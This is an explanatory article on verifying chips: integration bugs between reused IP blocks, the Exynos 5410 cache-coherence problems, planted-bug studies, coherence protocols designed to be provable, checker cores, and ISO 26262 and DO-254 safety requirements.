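Chip teams can buy parts of a chip ready-made instead of writing and checking them. A supplier writes the RTL for a processor core or a memory controller, verifies it and licenses it to many chip makers. Engineers call such a part an IP ("intellectual property") block, and a chip that combines many blocks a system on a chip (SoC).

### Verify once, use many times

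Reuse became the industry's main response to the productivity gap because it lets chips grow without a matching growth in staff. Suppose a block takes 20 person-years to verify, about as much as Intel needed for the Core i7's execution cluster. If 40 chips use the block, each chip's share is half a person-year. Later customers also benefit from earlier customers' bug reports.

Companies reuse their own work in the same way. O'Leary's slides show Intel's processor, graphics, imaging and wireless blocks going through successive generations, with each product combining several blocks. Many of Intel's arithmetic proofs descend from those for the Pentium 4, and O'Leary thought the cost of verifying a design again mattered more than the cost of verifying it the first time.

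It is hard to say what share of a modern SoC consists of reused blocks. *HardFails* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2019), a study of security bugs in hardware, says modern designs contain hundreds of in-house and third-party blocks, but that count does not give their share of the logic. Samsung's Exynos 5410, a phone chip from 2013, shows how much one company might buy. Its eight processor cores and the interconnect between them were Arm designs, and its graphics came from Imagination Technologies, according to *Samsung Updates Exynos 5 Octa (5420), Switches Back to ARM GPU* (Shimpi and Klug, 2013).

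The supplier checks each block on its own. The connections between blocks are new in every chip, so every buyer has to check them. A chip with 100 blocks has 4,950 pairs of blocks. Most pairs never exchange messages, but they may still share a clock, a power supply or a memory.

### What a block assumes about its neighbours

A supplier has to verify a block without knowing which chip it will go into. The testbench imitates the neighbouring blocks, and the engineers who write it have to make assumptions such as these:

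- **Clocks:** signals from a block with a different clock pass through a circuit that brings them into step.
- **Resets:** no neighbour sends a request until the block has finished starting up.
- **Power:** no neighbour switches off while it still owes a reply.
- **Addresses:** only accesses meant for the block reach it.
- **Ordering:** replies come back in the same order as the requests.

A chip built from reused blocks can fail even when none of the blocks has a bug. If a memory controller needs 16 clock cycles to start up and a processor sends its first request after 10, the request gets lost, although both blocks meet their specifications.

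The address assumption can lead to a failure. Software controls most devices on a chip by reading and writing addresses. A decoder looks up each address in a table of ranges and passes the access to the block assigned to that range. Suppose the table assigns addresses 4000 to 4999 to a controller for external memory chips, and 5000 to 5999 to a control block that holds settings for the whole chip. The chip allows an untrusted program to use the memory controller but not the control block.

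Now an engineer types the controller's upper limit as 5999. The program writes to address 5010. The access filter lets the write through because 5010 is in the controller's range, but the address also belongs to the control block, so the write changes a setting there. The tests for both blocks still pass because the controller's testbench sends only accesses that belong to the controller, and the control block correctly carries out writes that reach it.

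Dessouky and colleagues planted a fault of this kind in an open-source SoC, which let an untrusted peripheral reach the addresses of the chip's control block. Anyone comparing the two address ranges could quickly spot the overlap, but to check for it in the RTL, the researchers had to load 91 modules (units of RTL code) into a formal tool. When firmware sets an address range after the chip starts, the mistake may not be in the RTL at all.

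### The Exynos 5410

The Exynos 5410 had four fast Cortex-A15 cores for demanding work and four low-power Cortex-A7 cores for everything else. Each group of four, called a cluster, had its own cache. If an A15 core changes a value from 3 to 7, the 7 may stay in its cluster's cache while main memory still holds 3. An A7 core that reads main memory then gets the wrong value, although both cores are working correctly. Arm's CCI-400 interconnect prevents this by checking the other cluster's cache before it answers a read. Keeping the clusters' data consistent in this way is called cache coherence.

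Samsung sold the chip in some versions of its Galaxy S4 phone, with only one cluster running at a time. The explanations for this come from press reports, which differ. *Samsung's processor chaos affects Mobile divisions processor choice* (Martin R., 2013), a guest article citing unnamed sources, claimed that the interconnect was "crippled in silicon", that the phone did not power it on, and that Samsung had almost cancelled the chip. Samsung denied it. Martin R. then conceded that his sources might have been describing an earlier revision, since the chip had gone through four before it reached customers.

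Shimpi and Klug reported instead that the interconnect worked but its coherence was broken, and that Samsung had disabled coherence on the phone. The phone therefore had to write its caches out to main memory whenever it switched clusters, which took extra time and power. They added that neither Arm nor Samsung would discuss the bug publicly.

Messages on the Linux kernel's mailing lists are better evidence, because Samsung's own engineers wrote some of them. In November 2013, Tyrtov submitted Samsung's changes to Linux that ran all eight cores at once. *Exynos 5410 Dual cluster support* (Tyrtov, 2013) reported that the changes had passed testing on the company's reference board. When Tomasz Figa, another Samsung engineer, tried them on his ODROID-XU, a retail board with the same chip, Linux crashed while starting.

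In the same thread, Samsung's Dakhran (2013) replied that the reference board had an on/off switch for the interconnect, which seemed to control a pin on the chip. He got the same crash with the switch off. A developer signing as Mauro (2013) reported that the ODROID-XU connected this pin permanently to the supply voltage. Colin (2013) soldered a wire to the pin on a similar board and pulled it to ground. Linux still crashed, but with a different error. In the thread *add Exynos Dual Cluster Support*, another developer stopped the crash by changing the start-up sequence, but then four of the eight cores failed to start.

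In December, Tyrtov (2013) removed the interconnect and the A7 cores from the *Exynos 5410 support* submission and wrote that support for all eight cores would follow separately. By version 11, a developer who signed as Kevin could confirm only that the four A15 cores started. The openSUSE wiki's *HCL:OdroidXU* page still lists "known cache coherency issues" for the chip.

So Samsung could start all eight cores on its own board, but nobody in these discussions managed it on a retail one. This counts against the claim that the interconnect did not work in any copy of the chip, although a chip can start Linux and still make rare coherence errors. The boards' wiring, their firmware or the chip's revision could explain the difference, but we can't tell which from the messages. Klug (2013), in *Samsung Announces big.LITTLE MP Support in Exynos 5420*, reported that the next chip, with the same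 two kinds of core, had the fixes the interconnect needed. He did not say whether Arm or Samsung had made the original mistake.

A documented failure on the newer chip is much clearer. On Chromebook laptops, neither the firmware nor Linux switched on the interconnect for the core that starts the machine. Pitre, in *activate the CCI on boot CPU/cluster using the MCPM loopback*, changed Linux to do this, and all eight cores then started. He remarked that the firmware arguably should not have had to do it. Martinez Canillas (2015), in *Enable big.LITTLE CPUidle support*, called the firmware on two other boards with a related chip broken because of the state in which it left the interconnect.

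### Planted bugs in an open chip

Companies rarely publish their integration bugs, so Dessouky and colleagues, who included engineers from Intel, made a set that others could study. They planted bugs in PULPissimo, an open-source SoC with a RISC-V core, and modelled them on published security flaws and on Intel's experience. In 2018 they ran a competition, Hack@DAC, in which 54 teams looked for the bugs. The eight-hour final used PULPissimo, and most teams relied on reading and simulating the code. The researchers then tried two commercial formal techniques on the same bugs.

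The results cover 31 bugs. The researchers list 21 as planted and 10 as already in the design. They did not count integration bugs separately. The closest categories are bugs that involved more than one module and faults in address ranges. Modules are usually smaller than IP blocks, so some of the bugs in the table's second row lay inside a single block.

| Bugs | Total | Found by formal tools | Found by competitors | Missed by both |
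|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one module | 15 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Across several modules | 16 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| All | 31 | 15 | 19 | 5 |
| Address-range faults (included above) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Dessouky and colleagues concluded that bugs spanning several modules are extremely hard to detect, but their counts only partly support this. The competitors did slightly worse on these bugs than on the others, while the formal tools did much better on them.

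The formal tools had a large advantage, however, because the researchers already knew what each bug was and where to find it. They could write a property aimed at a specific bug and load only the relevant modules. When they tried to load the whole SoC, the tool ran out of memory and crashed. Engineers looking for unknown bugs would have to guess which modules to load. Even with this advantage, the researchers could write properties for only 17 of the 31 bugs.

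One of the five bugs that everybody missed was an encryption key in unprotected memory. The firmware decides where the key goes and which addresses to protect, so neither the competitors nor the formal tools could find the bug from the RTL alone. Another was a cryptography unit that did not work. Running one encryption and comparing the result with a known answer would probably have exposed it.

### Checks for the assembled chip

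One remedy is for the supplier to ship checks with the block. A UVM monitor, for example, can report when a neighbouring block violates one of the supplied block's assumptions. The best evidence comes from the Core i7, where similar checks on the proofs' assumptions often caught violations. But Intel wrote both the block and the checks, whereas a buyer depends on the supplier having written down every assumption. Suppliers also sell kits of ready-made properties for bus protocols, but Dessouky and colleagues noted that these covered only a few protocols.

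Engineers can also prove that the wires go where they should. In a formal connectivity check, they list the intended connections, such as "this output reaches that input whenever test mode is off", and a tool turns each line into a property and proves it. Wiring has little internal state, so the proofs are usually easy. PULPissimo had a fault that seems well suited to this check, a supervisor-mode signal that was connected to nothing. The competitors found it and the researchers' formal tools did not, but those tools used other techniques, so the study does not measure how well connectivity checks work. A connectivity check would have found the fault only if the engineers had included that signal in their list.

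Booting software on the whole chip in emulation tests the blocks, the wiring and the firmware together, and it exposed several bugs in the original Pentium. Software written to misbehave can find more. One Hack@DAC team ran C programs that tried to read and write protected memory, and by the researchers' account it found four bugs this way, including an overlap between three peripherals' address ranges. (The researchers' own results table marks two of the four as missed by the competitors, so the table above may slightly undercount them.)

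Emulation can't reproduce everything that happens in a finished product. Siemens, which sells emulators, warns in Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* that software can boot in emulation and the product can still fail under real operating conditions, often where "separately verified assumptions meet".

### When correct parts do make a correct whole

A supplier can prove only a conditional statement about a block, namely that it behaves properly if its neighbours do what the supplier assumed. Call the first block's assumption A₁ and its guarantee G₁, and the second block's A₂ and G₂. The suppliers have proved that A₁ implies G₁ and that A₂ implies G₂. The buyer needs G₁ and G₂ to hold without any "if". Engineers call the method for getting there assume-guarantee reasoning, and it works under four conditions:

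1. Each block's guarantee implies its neighbour's assumption, so G₂ implies A₁ and G₁ implies A₂. In the reset example, the processor never guaranteed that it would wait 16 cycles.
2. The argument does not go round in a circle. Suppose each block guarantees to send a message eventually if the other one does. Both can stay silent forever without breaking either guarantee.
3. The blocks affect each other only in ways that the assumptions and guarantees describe.
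4. The guarantees together imply what the whole chip is supposed to do. This failed in one of the Core i7 bugs, where the agreed protocol was wrong.

Two blocks can safely rely on each other's guarantees if each block's behaviour in one clock cycle depends only on what the other did in earlier cycles. If both start correctly, and being correct up to cycle *n* makes both correct in cycle *n* + 1, they stay correct forever. This induction works for guarantees that something bad never happens, but not for guarantees that something good eventually will.

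The third condition is easy to break without noticing. Dessouky and colleagues found two examples in Ariane, another open RISC-V processor. When Ariane returned from the operating system to an ordinary program, data it had fetched early with the system's privileges stayed in the cache. The program could detect traces of that data by timing its own memory accesses. Ariane also took a different number of cycles to reject a forbidden address than to reject an unmapped one, which can help an attacker work out how memory is laid out. A specification that covers only results would allow both. An engineer checking for either by hand would have to follow signals through at least seven modules.

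Arithmetic comes closest to meeting all four conditions. In the Pentium 4 multiplier, the partial products passed in one direction only, so Intel's proof was not circular. According to O'Leary, Intel had already joined the proofs for the Pentium Pro's whole floating-point unit using a software-checked argument. An interconnect between two clusters is much harder to verify this way, because messages go in both directions and each side may have to wait for the other.

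## Designs simplified or restated so that they can be checked

Engineers can also change a design, or describe it differently, so that there is less to check. Researchers have tried this most thoroughly on cache coherence, the feature that Samsung reportedly disabled on the Exynos 5410.

### A simple protocol and its states

In a protocol called MSI, each cache labels its copy of a block of memory as Modified, Shared or Invalid. *Modified* means that the cache has the only valid copy and can write to it. *Shared* means that the cache can read the block but not write to it, and that other caches may have copies too. *Invalid* means that the cache has no usable copy.

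Suppose caches 1 and 2 both hold a copy of a block, labeled Shared, and core 1 wants to write to it. Cache 1 sends a request to a directory, which lists the caches that hold each block. The directory tells cache 2 to discard its copy, cache 2 acknowledges this, and cache 1 changes its label to Modified. While these messages travel, cache 1 is in a waiting state between Shared and Modified, and core 2 may ask to write to the same block. The protocol must respond correctly to every overlap of this kind.

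Engineers can check a protocol with a model checker such as Murphi, which searches every state the whole system can reach. In *High-Speed Formal Verification of Heterogeneous Coherence Hierarchies* (2013), Beu, Poovey and colleagues ran this search on a directory version of MESI, which adds a fourth label for a sole, unchanged copy.

| Caches | Reachable states | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 599 | 0.1 seconds |
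| 3 | 7,077 | 0.13 seconds |
| 4 | 108,203 | 3.3 seconds |
| 5 | 1,345,019 | 92 seconds |
| 6 | 26,361,918 | 4.4 hours |

Six caches have only 76 legal combinations of the four labels. The other 26 million states come from differences in which messages are in transit, what each cache is waiting for and what the directory has recorded. Each added cache multiplied the total by 12 to 20. Even at the lowest rate, eight caches, one for each core of the Exynos 5410, would give about 3.7 billion states.

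When two states differ only in which cache is which, the search needs to check only one of them. Beu and colleagues cite earlier work in which such symmetries cut the search by as much as 90 percent, but even a 90 percent cut would not offset the growth from adding one cache.

The choice of protocol matters more. With four caches, a protocol that broadcasts its requests had 40 times as many states as the MESI protocol. *Revisiting the Complexity of Hardware Cache Coherence and Some Implications* (2014) compared MESI with DeNovo, a simpler protocol designed together with the software that runs on it. With only two cores and one memory address, MESI had 15 times as many states as DeNovo and took 20 times as long to check. DeNovo still had three bugs, though they were fairly easy to fix.

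### Protocols designed to be proved for any number of cores

Checking a protocol with six caches does not prove that it will work with sixteen. *Fractal Coherence* (Zhang, Lebeck and Sorin, 2010) proposed restricting the protocol so that checking a small system does prove that larger ones work. A fractal is a shape whose parts are smaller copies of the whole, and the paper's example protocol, TreeFractal, arranges the cores in a tree with the same property. Each node at the bottom has a core, its private caches and a share of the memory. Each junction above keeps a record of what the caches below it hold.

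The proof has two steps:

1. Check the smallest system, two nodes and the top of the tree, by exhaustive search.
2. Show that a subtree one level taller looks exactly the same from outside as the subtree it replaces.

Engineers can then repeatedly replace subtrees with taller ones without changing how the rest of the system behaves. Zhang and colleagues proved by induction that the two steps are enough for a system of any size. Lintzmayer, in a summary of *Fractal Coherence*, reports that Murphi took three hours to explore the 12,031,400 states of the smallest system, and that a second tool confirmed the equivalence automatically.

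The second step works only if nothing outside a subtree can detect how many cores are inside. This rules out two common ways of saving time, which *Fractal++* (Voskuilen and Vijaykumar, 2014) describes. In a conventional directory protocol, a cache that holds the data can send it straight to the cache that requested it, but in a fractal protocol the data must go through the tree. A conventional directory can also invalidate copies in eight caches at the same time, whereas a fractal protocol has to do part of this in a fixed order.

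Zhang and colleagues found that TreeFractal performed comparably to conventional protocols. Lintzmayer notes that it did best with two or four cores, where exhaustive search is practical anyway. It did worse in later simulations with more cores. *High-performance fractal coherence* (2014) introduced a version that ran 57 percent faster than TreeFractal on 16 cores and came within 3 percent of a conventional directory. This implies that TreeFractal had less than two-thirds of the directory's performance.

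Voskuilen and Vijaykumar found that the best earlier fractal protocol was 8 percent slower than a directory on average, and 26 percent slower at worst, with 32 cores on one chip. With the cores spread over four chips, where messages take longer, the figures were 12 and 34 percent. Their own version was almost as fast as the directory and could still be proved correct for any size. All these results come from simulations by people proposing a replacement, but they agree that the first design was noticeably slower.

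*PVCoherence* (Zhang, Bingham and colleagues, 2014) covers flat protocols, in which one directory coordinates all the caches. It relies on parametric verification, which usually models two or three caches in full and replaces the rest with a single stand-in that can send any message at any time. A protocol that is safe with this stand-in is safe with any number of real caches. At first the search reports false errors, because the stand-in does things that no real cache would do. The engineer rules out each false error with a statement about real caches, such as "no cache returns a block it does not have", which the tool must also prove.

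Parametric verification works badly when the protocol depends on the number of caches or their order. If caches wait for a block in a queue, for example, one stand-in cannot easily represent all their places in it. *PVCoherence* gives architects guidelines for avoiding features that the method cannot handle. In a 2013 dissertation covering both approaches, *Scalably Verifiable Cache Coherence*, Zhang argued that architects should treat ease of verification as a design goal alongside speed, power and chip area. He reported no loss of performance from doing so, but the later simulations of TreeFractal do not support that claim.

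Many chips are hierarchical, with clusters of cores that each run their own protocol. Matthews, Bingham and Sorin (2016), in *Verifiable Hierarchical Protocols with Network Invariants on Parametric Systems*, noted that parametric tools cannot handle the asymmetry of such hierarchies. Beu and colleagues put a standard gateway between the levels to hide each cluster's internal messages from the others, and reported that this reduced the effort of verification by several orders of magnitude. Two independent parts with 1,000 states each have a million combined states, but checking them separately involves only 2,000.

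The latest work proves that a method of joining protocols is correct, instead of proving each combination separately. *A Formally Verified Foundation for Compositional Heterogeneous Coherence* (Zhang, Goens and colleagues, 2026) proves that one such method gives the correct memory behaviour for a wide class of protocols, with the proof checked in the proof assistant Lean.

These proofs are about protocols, which describe the messages the caches exchange. Engineers still have to show that the RTL follows the protocol.

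### A small core that checks a large one

*DIVA* (Austin, 1999) proposed leaving the complicated processor as it was and adding a simple one to check it. The complicated processor still guesses ahead and reorders instructions for speed. Before any result becomes permanent, it passes the instruction, its inputs and its result to the checker, which confirms that the inputs are correct and repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the checker keeps its own, and the complicated processor discards its unfinished work and restarts from the next instruction.

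With the Arm forwarding bug described earlier, a checker would have read the correct value from the register, computed 6 instead of 18 and corrected the error while the program ran. It could also have caught the Pentium's wrong divisions by multiplying each answer by the divisor.

The checker can be simple because it relies on work the main core has already done. It doesn't have to predict branches, and it receives all the inputs with each instruction, so it can work on several instructions at once without waiting for one to supply the next. It also has far fewer states than the main core, which makes it realistic to prove formally that it follows the instruction set. Designers can reuse much of that proof when they change the main core, as long as the instruction set stays the same. They would still want to test the main core, because correcting frequent mistakes would slow the chip down.

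Austin listed other possible benefits in a later talk, *Building Buggy Chips*, including resistance to errors caused by radiation and more aggressive circuit designs. A checker with a different design from the main core can also catch design bugs. Some car makers use duplicated cores to detect random faults, but this method misses design bugs because identical cores have the same ones.

The approach works only if the checker and the logic that stops and restarts the main core are correct. If the main core hangs, there is no result to check, so the chip also needs a timer. When several cores share memory, the checker may read a location slightly later than the main core did, after another core has legitimately changed it. A checker that compares results would also not detect a leak such as Spectre.

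### Models written before the RTL

Schubert explained in 2003 that the RTL of Intel's Pentium 4 was very low-level, which let designers tune it for speed but made it harder to understand. For the next processor, Intel expected to write a high-level model of the microarchitecture first. Schubert's team believed this would slow the growth in bugs, reveal them earlier, and let formal tools handle much larger parts of the chip.

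It is hard to judge whether this worked for whole processors, because Intel's published bug counts stop at the projection of 25,000. Seger's and O'Leary's accounts suggest that it may not have, since more than a decade later Intel's designers were still rewriting RTL on a huge scale and working largely from English specifications.

Abstract models have worked better for protocols, where a model of manageable size can describe the whole problem. Engineers at Sun Microsystems formally checked a model of a complex coherence protocol early in a project, according to Electronic Design's *Formal Methodology Validates Cache-Coherence Protocol* (2009). The article argues that if a protocol bug is found only in finished silicon, the team must return almost to the start of the design.

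Ikram, Akkawi and colleagues describe similar work at the chip maker Cavium in *Design and Verification of a Multichip Coherence Protocol*. The team wrote the protocol as tables of states and transitions and checked it with formal tools and simulation. They found design bugs, as well as missing features that tests of finished RTL would be unlikely to reveal. They then used the same models to check the microarchitecture.

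Software can also write the difficult part of a protocol. *HieraGen*, by Oswald, Nagarajan and Sorin, starts from a simple protocol for each level of a hierarchy, in which every request finishes before the next one starts. It then generates the full protocol, including the waiting states and the responses to overlapping requests. The architect has much less to write, but the generated protocol has as many states as any other and still needs checking.

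High-level synthesis applies the same idea to circuits. An engineer writes an algorithm in a language such as C++, and a tool decides what happens in each clock cycle and produces the RTL. The C++ runs much faster than an RTL simulation, so the engineer can test the algorithm on far more data. Someone still has to check that the RTL matches the C++ and that the block communicates correctly with its neighbours. High-level synthesis suits blocks that repeat a regular calculation, such as those for video and signal processing. It is less useful for a fast processor core, because much of the design work there is deciding what happens in each cycle.

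### A small processor proved correct

Very simple processors can now have proofs that cover nearly all their behaviour. Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) describe such a proof in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*. The processor is a Microsoft core for small embedded devices, with a three-stage pipeline and no branch predictor, virtual memory or built-in cache.

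Researchers proved that a processor core, given the same starting state as its Sail specification, exchanges exactly the stream of data with memory that the specification requires. They also proved that the core never gets stuck, provided that memory and interrupts respond within a set time, and they separately verified the logic that fetches instructions. A new tool translated the Sail specification into SystemVerilog, so nobody had to rewrite it by hand.

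Every proof holds for programs of any length. Most use *k*-induction. The tool first shows that a property holds for the first *k* clock cycles, then that whenever the property has held for *k* cycles in a row, it also holds in the next. The second step often fails at first because the tool considers states the processor can never reach. The engineers studied each failure and wrote an invariant to exclude those states, much as Intel's team had done for the Core i7. Ploix and colleagues thought unbounded proofs were a reasonable aim only because the core was small and simple.

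The work found about 30 bugs, most of them in the CHERI extensions. CHERI replaces ordinary memory addresses with "capabilities", which also record the region a program may use and what it may do there. To save space, CHERIoT-Ibex compresses the two ends of the region into nine bits each and a shared exponent. For a region of 1,000 bytes, the exponent makes both ends multiples of 2, so the core can't exactly record a region of that size that starts at address 4,001. The core therefore needs many checks for cases that don't fit this format.

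Four of the bugs broke CHERI's central rule that a program can never use one capability to create another with wider access. Ploix and colleagues found only one bug when they verified standard Ibex, which lacks the CHERI extensions, in the same way. The difference roughly indicates how many bugs a single new feature can add, although the standard core had also been in use for longer.

A separate project, *VeriCHERI* (2024), verified the security of the same core on one desktop workstation with 128 GB of memory. Hunt and Sawada had earlier proved in *Verifying the FM9801 Microarchitecture* that a more complex design correctly implemented its instruction set. But they had written that design in their theorem prover's logic, so the proof did not cover RTL for a commercial chip.

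### Why the fastest processors rarely make the trade

Embedded devices lose little by using a core like CHERIoT-Ibex, which is simple mainly because such devices need small, cheap processors. A laptop or server processor needs the caches, branch prediction and out-of-order execution that CHERIoT-Ibex lacks. Without caches, for example, a laptop or server processor would spend much of its time waiting for main memory.

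Simplifying just one part has drawbacks too. If a protocol were 8 percent slower on average and 26 percent slower at worst, the slowdown would show up in every published comparison with a competitor's chip, while customers would never notice the bugs the protocol prevented. Some simpler protocols also need programmers to mark how their programs share data, and a processor maker cannot assume that all existing software has these markings.

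Simplifying a protocol may now sacrifice less performance and energy efficiency than it once did. *Neat* (2021) describes a protocol in which caches discard their own copies when necessary, so a directory doesn't have to invalidate them. It is easier to verify than MESI, with comparable performance and energy use. But a company that adopted such a protocol would be replacing one that had run in millions of machines with one that had run only in simulation, and it would have to check the new RTL from the beginning. Most makers of fast processors have found it easier to keep the established protocol, check a model of it with a few caches, and test the rest.

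## ISO 26262 and DO-254: rules for chips in cars and aircraft

Makers of laptop processors decide for themselves how much checking is enough, but makers of chips that steer cars or help to fly aircraft have to follow outside rules, under which the amount of checking depends mainly on how much harm a failure could do. The car industry uses ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization for the safety of a vehicle's electronics. Aircraft makers use DO-254, which the American aviation standards body RTCA published in 2000.

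ISO 26262 is voluntary. In *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a study for the American road safety regulator, Van Eikema Hommes (2016) distinguished process standards like this one, which set out the work to be done and who does it, from federal safety rules, which set minimum vehicle performance.

### Levels set by harm

A team following ISO 26262 first identifies what could go wrong on the road. It scores each hazard for severity (1 to 3, where 3 means people could die), exposure (1 to 4, for how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means fewer than nine in ten drivers could usually avoid the harm). The standard combines the scores using a table, which gives the same result as adding them. A total of 10 is Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D, the strictest. A total of 9 is C, 8 is B,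 7 is A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

If a steering motor could pull a car sideways at motorway speed, the hazard scores 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, which makes it ASIL D. If the motor worked only while parking, the scores might be 1, 4 and 2, which is ASIL A. The same chip could control the motor in both cases.

Van Eikema Hommes thought the industry needed more data to support its exposure and controllability scores, and suggested using severity alone where nobody has a sound estimate of the probability of failure. DO-254 already bases its levels on severity alone.

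| Level | Worst effect of a failure | American regulator's 2022 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft may be unable to fly on and land safely | Applies |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Applies |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | A limited set of objectives applies |
| D | Minor | Not required |
| E | None | Outside the guidance |

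Neither scale depends on the number of transistors. A small chip that controls brakes can be ASIL D, while a huge chip that runs a car's entertainment screen may have no safety level. A larger design still costs more to verify, because it has more requirements to test at whatever level applies.

Complexity also directly affects the rules for aircraft. Under *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), the current guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, a custom chip counts as simple only if tests and analysis can show that it works correctly under all foreseeable conditions. Simple chips need much less paperwork. DO-254's definition might have let a company classify a complicated chip as simple by verifying it exhaustively with formal tools. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance* (2022) rules this out because the classification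 depends on the design's content, not on how the company verifies it.

### From a hazard to a test

Under ISO 26262, engineers have to connect each hazard to the tests that address it. For the steering motor, the chain might look like this:

1. **Safety goal:** the motor must not turn the wheels without a command.
2. **System requirement:** if the measured force differs from the commanded force, the system cuts power to the motor.
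3. **Chip requirement:** the chip raises an error signal within 10 microseconds of a mismatch.
4. **Test:** engineers force a mismatch in simulation and time the signal.

Each requirement inherits the level of the one above it, so the error signal is ASIL D too. The links work in both directions. If somebody changes the 10-microsecond figure, the team can see which tests to repeat, and an assessor can trace a given circuit back to the hazard it is there to prevent.

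The level also determines which methods the team should use. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reproduces a table of methods for error handling in software. Graceful degradation, in which a system keeps working with reduced functions, is "recommended" at levels A and B and "highly recommended" at C and D. Independent parallel redundancy is "highly recommended" only at D.

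### Breaking the chip on purpose

A correctly designed chip can still fail in use, for example when a wire breaks or radiation flips a stored bit. Safety-critical chips therefore contain safety mechanisms, such as a second core that repeats the first one's calculations or extra memory bits that reveal an error. Engineers test these mechanisms by fault injection, which ISO 26262 highly recommends for chip development, according to *Accelerating Transient Fault Injection Campaigns by using Dynamic HDL Slicing* (2020).

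Engineers simulate a program on the fault-free design and record the outputs. Then they run it again with one fault, such as a wire stuck at 0 or a register bit flipped for one clock cycle, and check whether the outputs change and whether the safety mechanism detects the fault. If 4,000 of 10,000 injected faults would corrupt an output and the mechanism detects 3,960 of those, it has detected 99 percent of the dangerous faults.

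Fault injection resembles mutation testing, which checks whether the testbench would catch a designer's mistake, but its purpose is to show whether the finished chip would detect a failure in its own hardware.

Fault injection also has too many possible cases to simulate them all. A design with 10,000 register bits running a test of 100,000 cycles has a billion possible one-cycle bit flips, and each needs its own simulation. The 2020 paper narrows these down by tracing which parts of the RTL can affect the outputs at each point, and injects only faults that would make the system fail if it had no safety mechanism.

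### The hardware metrics

Engineers measure failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 has three targets:

- **Single-point fault metric, at least 99 percent.** This is the share of the failure rate that cannot cause harm directly, because the fault is harmless or a safety mechanism deals with it.
- **Latent fault metric, at least 90 percent.** A latent fault goes unnoticed until another fault makes it dangerous. A broken error detector does no damage until the memory it protects also fails.
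- **Overall rate of dangerous random failures, under 10 FIT.** If a million cars each drove 400 hours a year, a function exactly at this limit would fail dangerously about four times a year across all of them.

The limit for levels B and C is 100 FIT. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (*In Compliance Magazine*) lists it as required for C and recommended for B.

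Here is the single-point metric for an invented chip, assuming that every fault would be dangerous if nothing caught it.

| Part | Failure rate (FIT) | Share of faults caught | Missed (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor core | 50 | 99 percent | 0.5 |
| Memory | 40 | 99.5 percent | 0.2 |
| Clock | 10 | 90 percent | 1.0 |
| Total | 100 | | 1.7 |

The chip misses 1.7 FIT out of 100, so its metric is 98.3 percent, which is enough for ASIL C (97 percent) but not D. The clock causes a tenth of the failures but more than half of the missed ones. A better monitor that caught 99 percent of clock faults would cut the missed failures to 0.8 FIT and raise the metric to 99.2 percent.

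Texas Instruments (2021) published figures for a chip that connects a car's electronics to its CAN data network. Its safety-related faults add up to 19.08 FIT, of which 3.67 are dangerous and go undetected, so the metric is about 81 percent. The chip uses about a third of a 10 FIT budget, but to reach 99 percent on its own, its undetected dangerous faults could total no more than 0.19 FIT. This doesn't rule it out of an ASIL D system, since the targets apply to the whole function and other components can detect some of its faults. The example shows why the standard has both kinds of target. With only the 10 FIT limit, a company could comply by using a few reliable parts and no protection.

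The safety mechanisms need checking too. Grosse, Hampton and colleagues point out in their slides, *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, that a fault in the part of a mechanism that acts on errors can itself cause the harm the mechanism was meant to prevent.

### Testing an avionics chip against its requirements

An aircraft maker needs a regulator's approval before its aircraft can carry passengers, so it has to show its evidence to officials. The FAA guidance and its European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020), both recognise DO-254 as one acceptable way to comply. A company may propose another method, but EASA must agree that it is equally safe.

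In avionics, unlike at Intel, "validation" means checking that the requirements are correct and complete, and "verification" means checking that the chip meets them. Engineers write tests from the requirements, and reviewers confirm that each test suits its requirement and that the tests cover every requirement. The team must also check that signals arrive in time across the expected range of temperatures, supply voltages and manufacturing variation.

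At levels A and B, engineers must also write testable requirements for the chip's behaviour under abnormal conditions and trace the detailed design back to the requirements. Validation must be independent, which in practice means that a requirement's author can't be the only person to approve it.

Independent checking of this kind catches carelessness and blind spots, but two people can misread the same ambiguous sentence in the same way. Arm's engineers once changed a correct test to match a faulty simulator. A second reviewer working from the simulator would probably have approved the change.

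Levels A and B also require a further analysis, usually done by examining the design element by element. Engineers can use code coverage for this, measured while running the tests written from requirements. If those tests never reach a line of RTL, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the chip contains logic that nobody asked for. The team has to analyse and justify every element left uncovered. The FAA warns that full code coverage does not show that requirements-based testing was complete.

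A company that buys parts still has these duties. For a bought-in IP block, it has to plan how to verify the block itself, the block after layout, and its connections to the rest of the chip. The company usually can't see the design of a ready-made processor, and the FAA accepts that verifying every configuration of a complex one is impractical. The company must instead study the processor's published errata, test a remedy for each one that matters, and, at levels A and B, show that unused functions can't disturb the ones in use.

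### Checking the tools

Chip engineers depend on software that could itself be wrong. A faulty layout tool could put a bug into the chip, and a faulty simulator could miss one. The FAA prefers that engineers check a tool's output by some other means. They can check a layout tool by testing the physical chip, and a simulator by repeating some of its tests on the real chip or a different simulator and comparing the results.

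A company may also cite a tool's record on earlier projects, but it needs evidence that the record is relevant, and for design tools the record alone is not enough. The record generally applies only to one version of the tool.

The FAA treats a tool as a verification tool if it generates tests and uses coverage to decide when the requirements have been verified. On that reading, the AI agents that now write tests would need an independent check of their work at levels A and B if they kept writing tests until coverage reached its target. Engineers quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Limiting AI/ML Tools To Ensure Physical AI Safety, Security* take a similar view. Rajesh Velegalati of Keysight, a maker of design software, said that AI tools should have reproducible, auditable outputs and that a human should give the final approval.

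### What compliance shows

A company that has followed either standard can produce evidence linking each hazard or requirement to a test. Under ISO 26262, it can also show that the chip's calculated rate of dangerous random failures is low. Neither result rules out design bugs.

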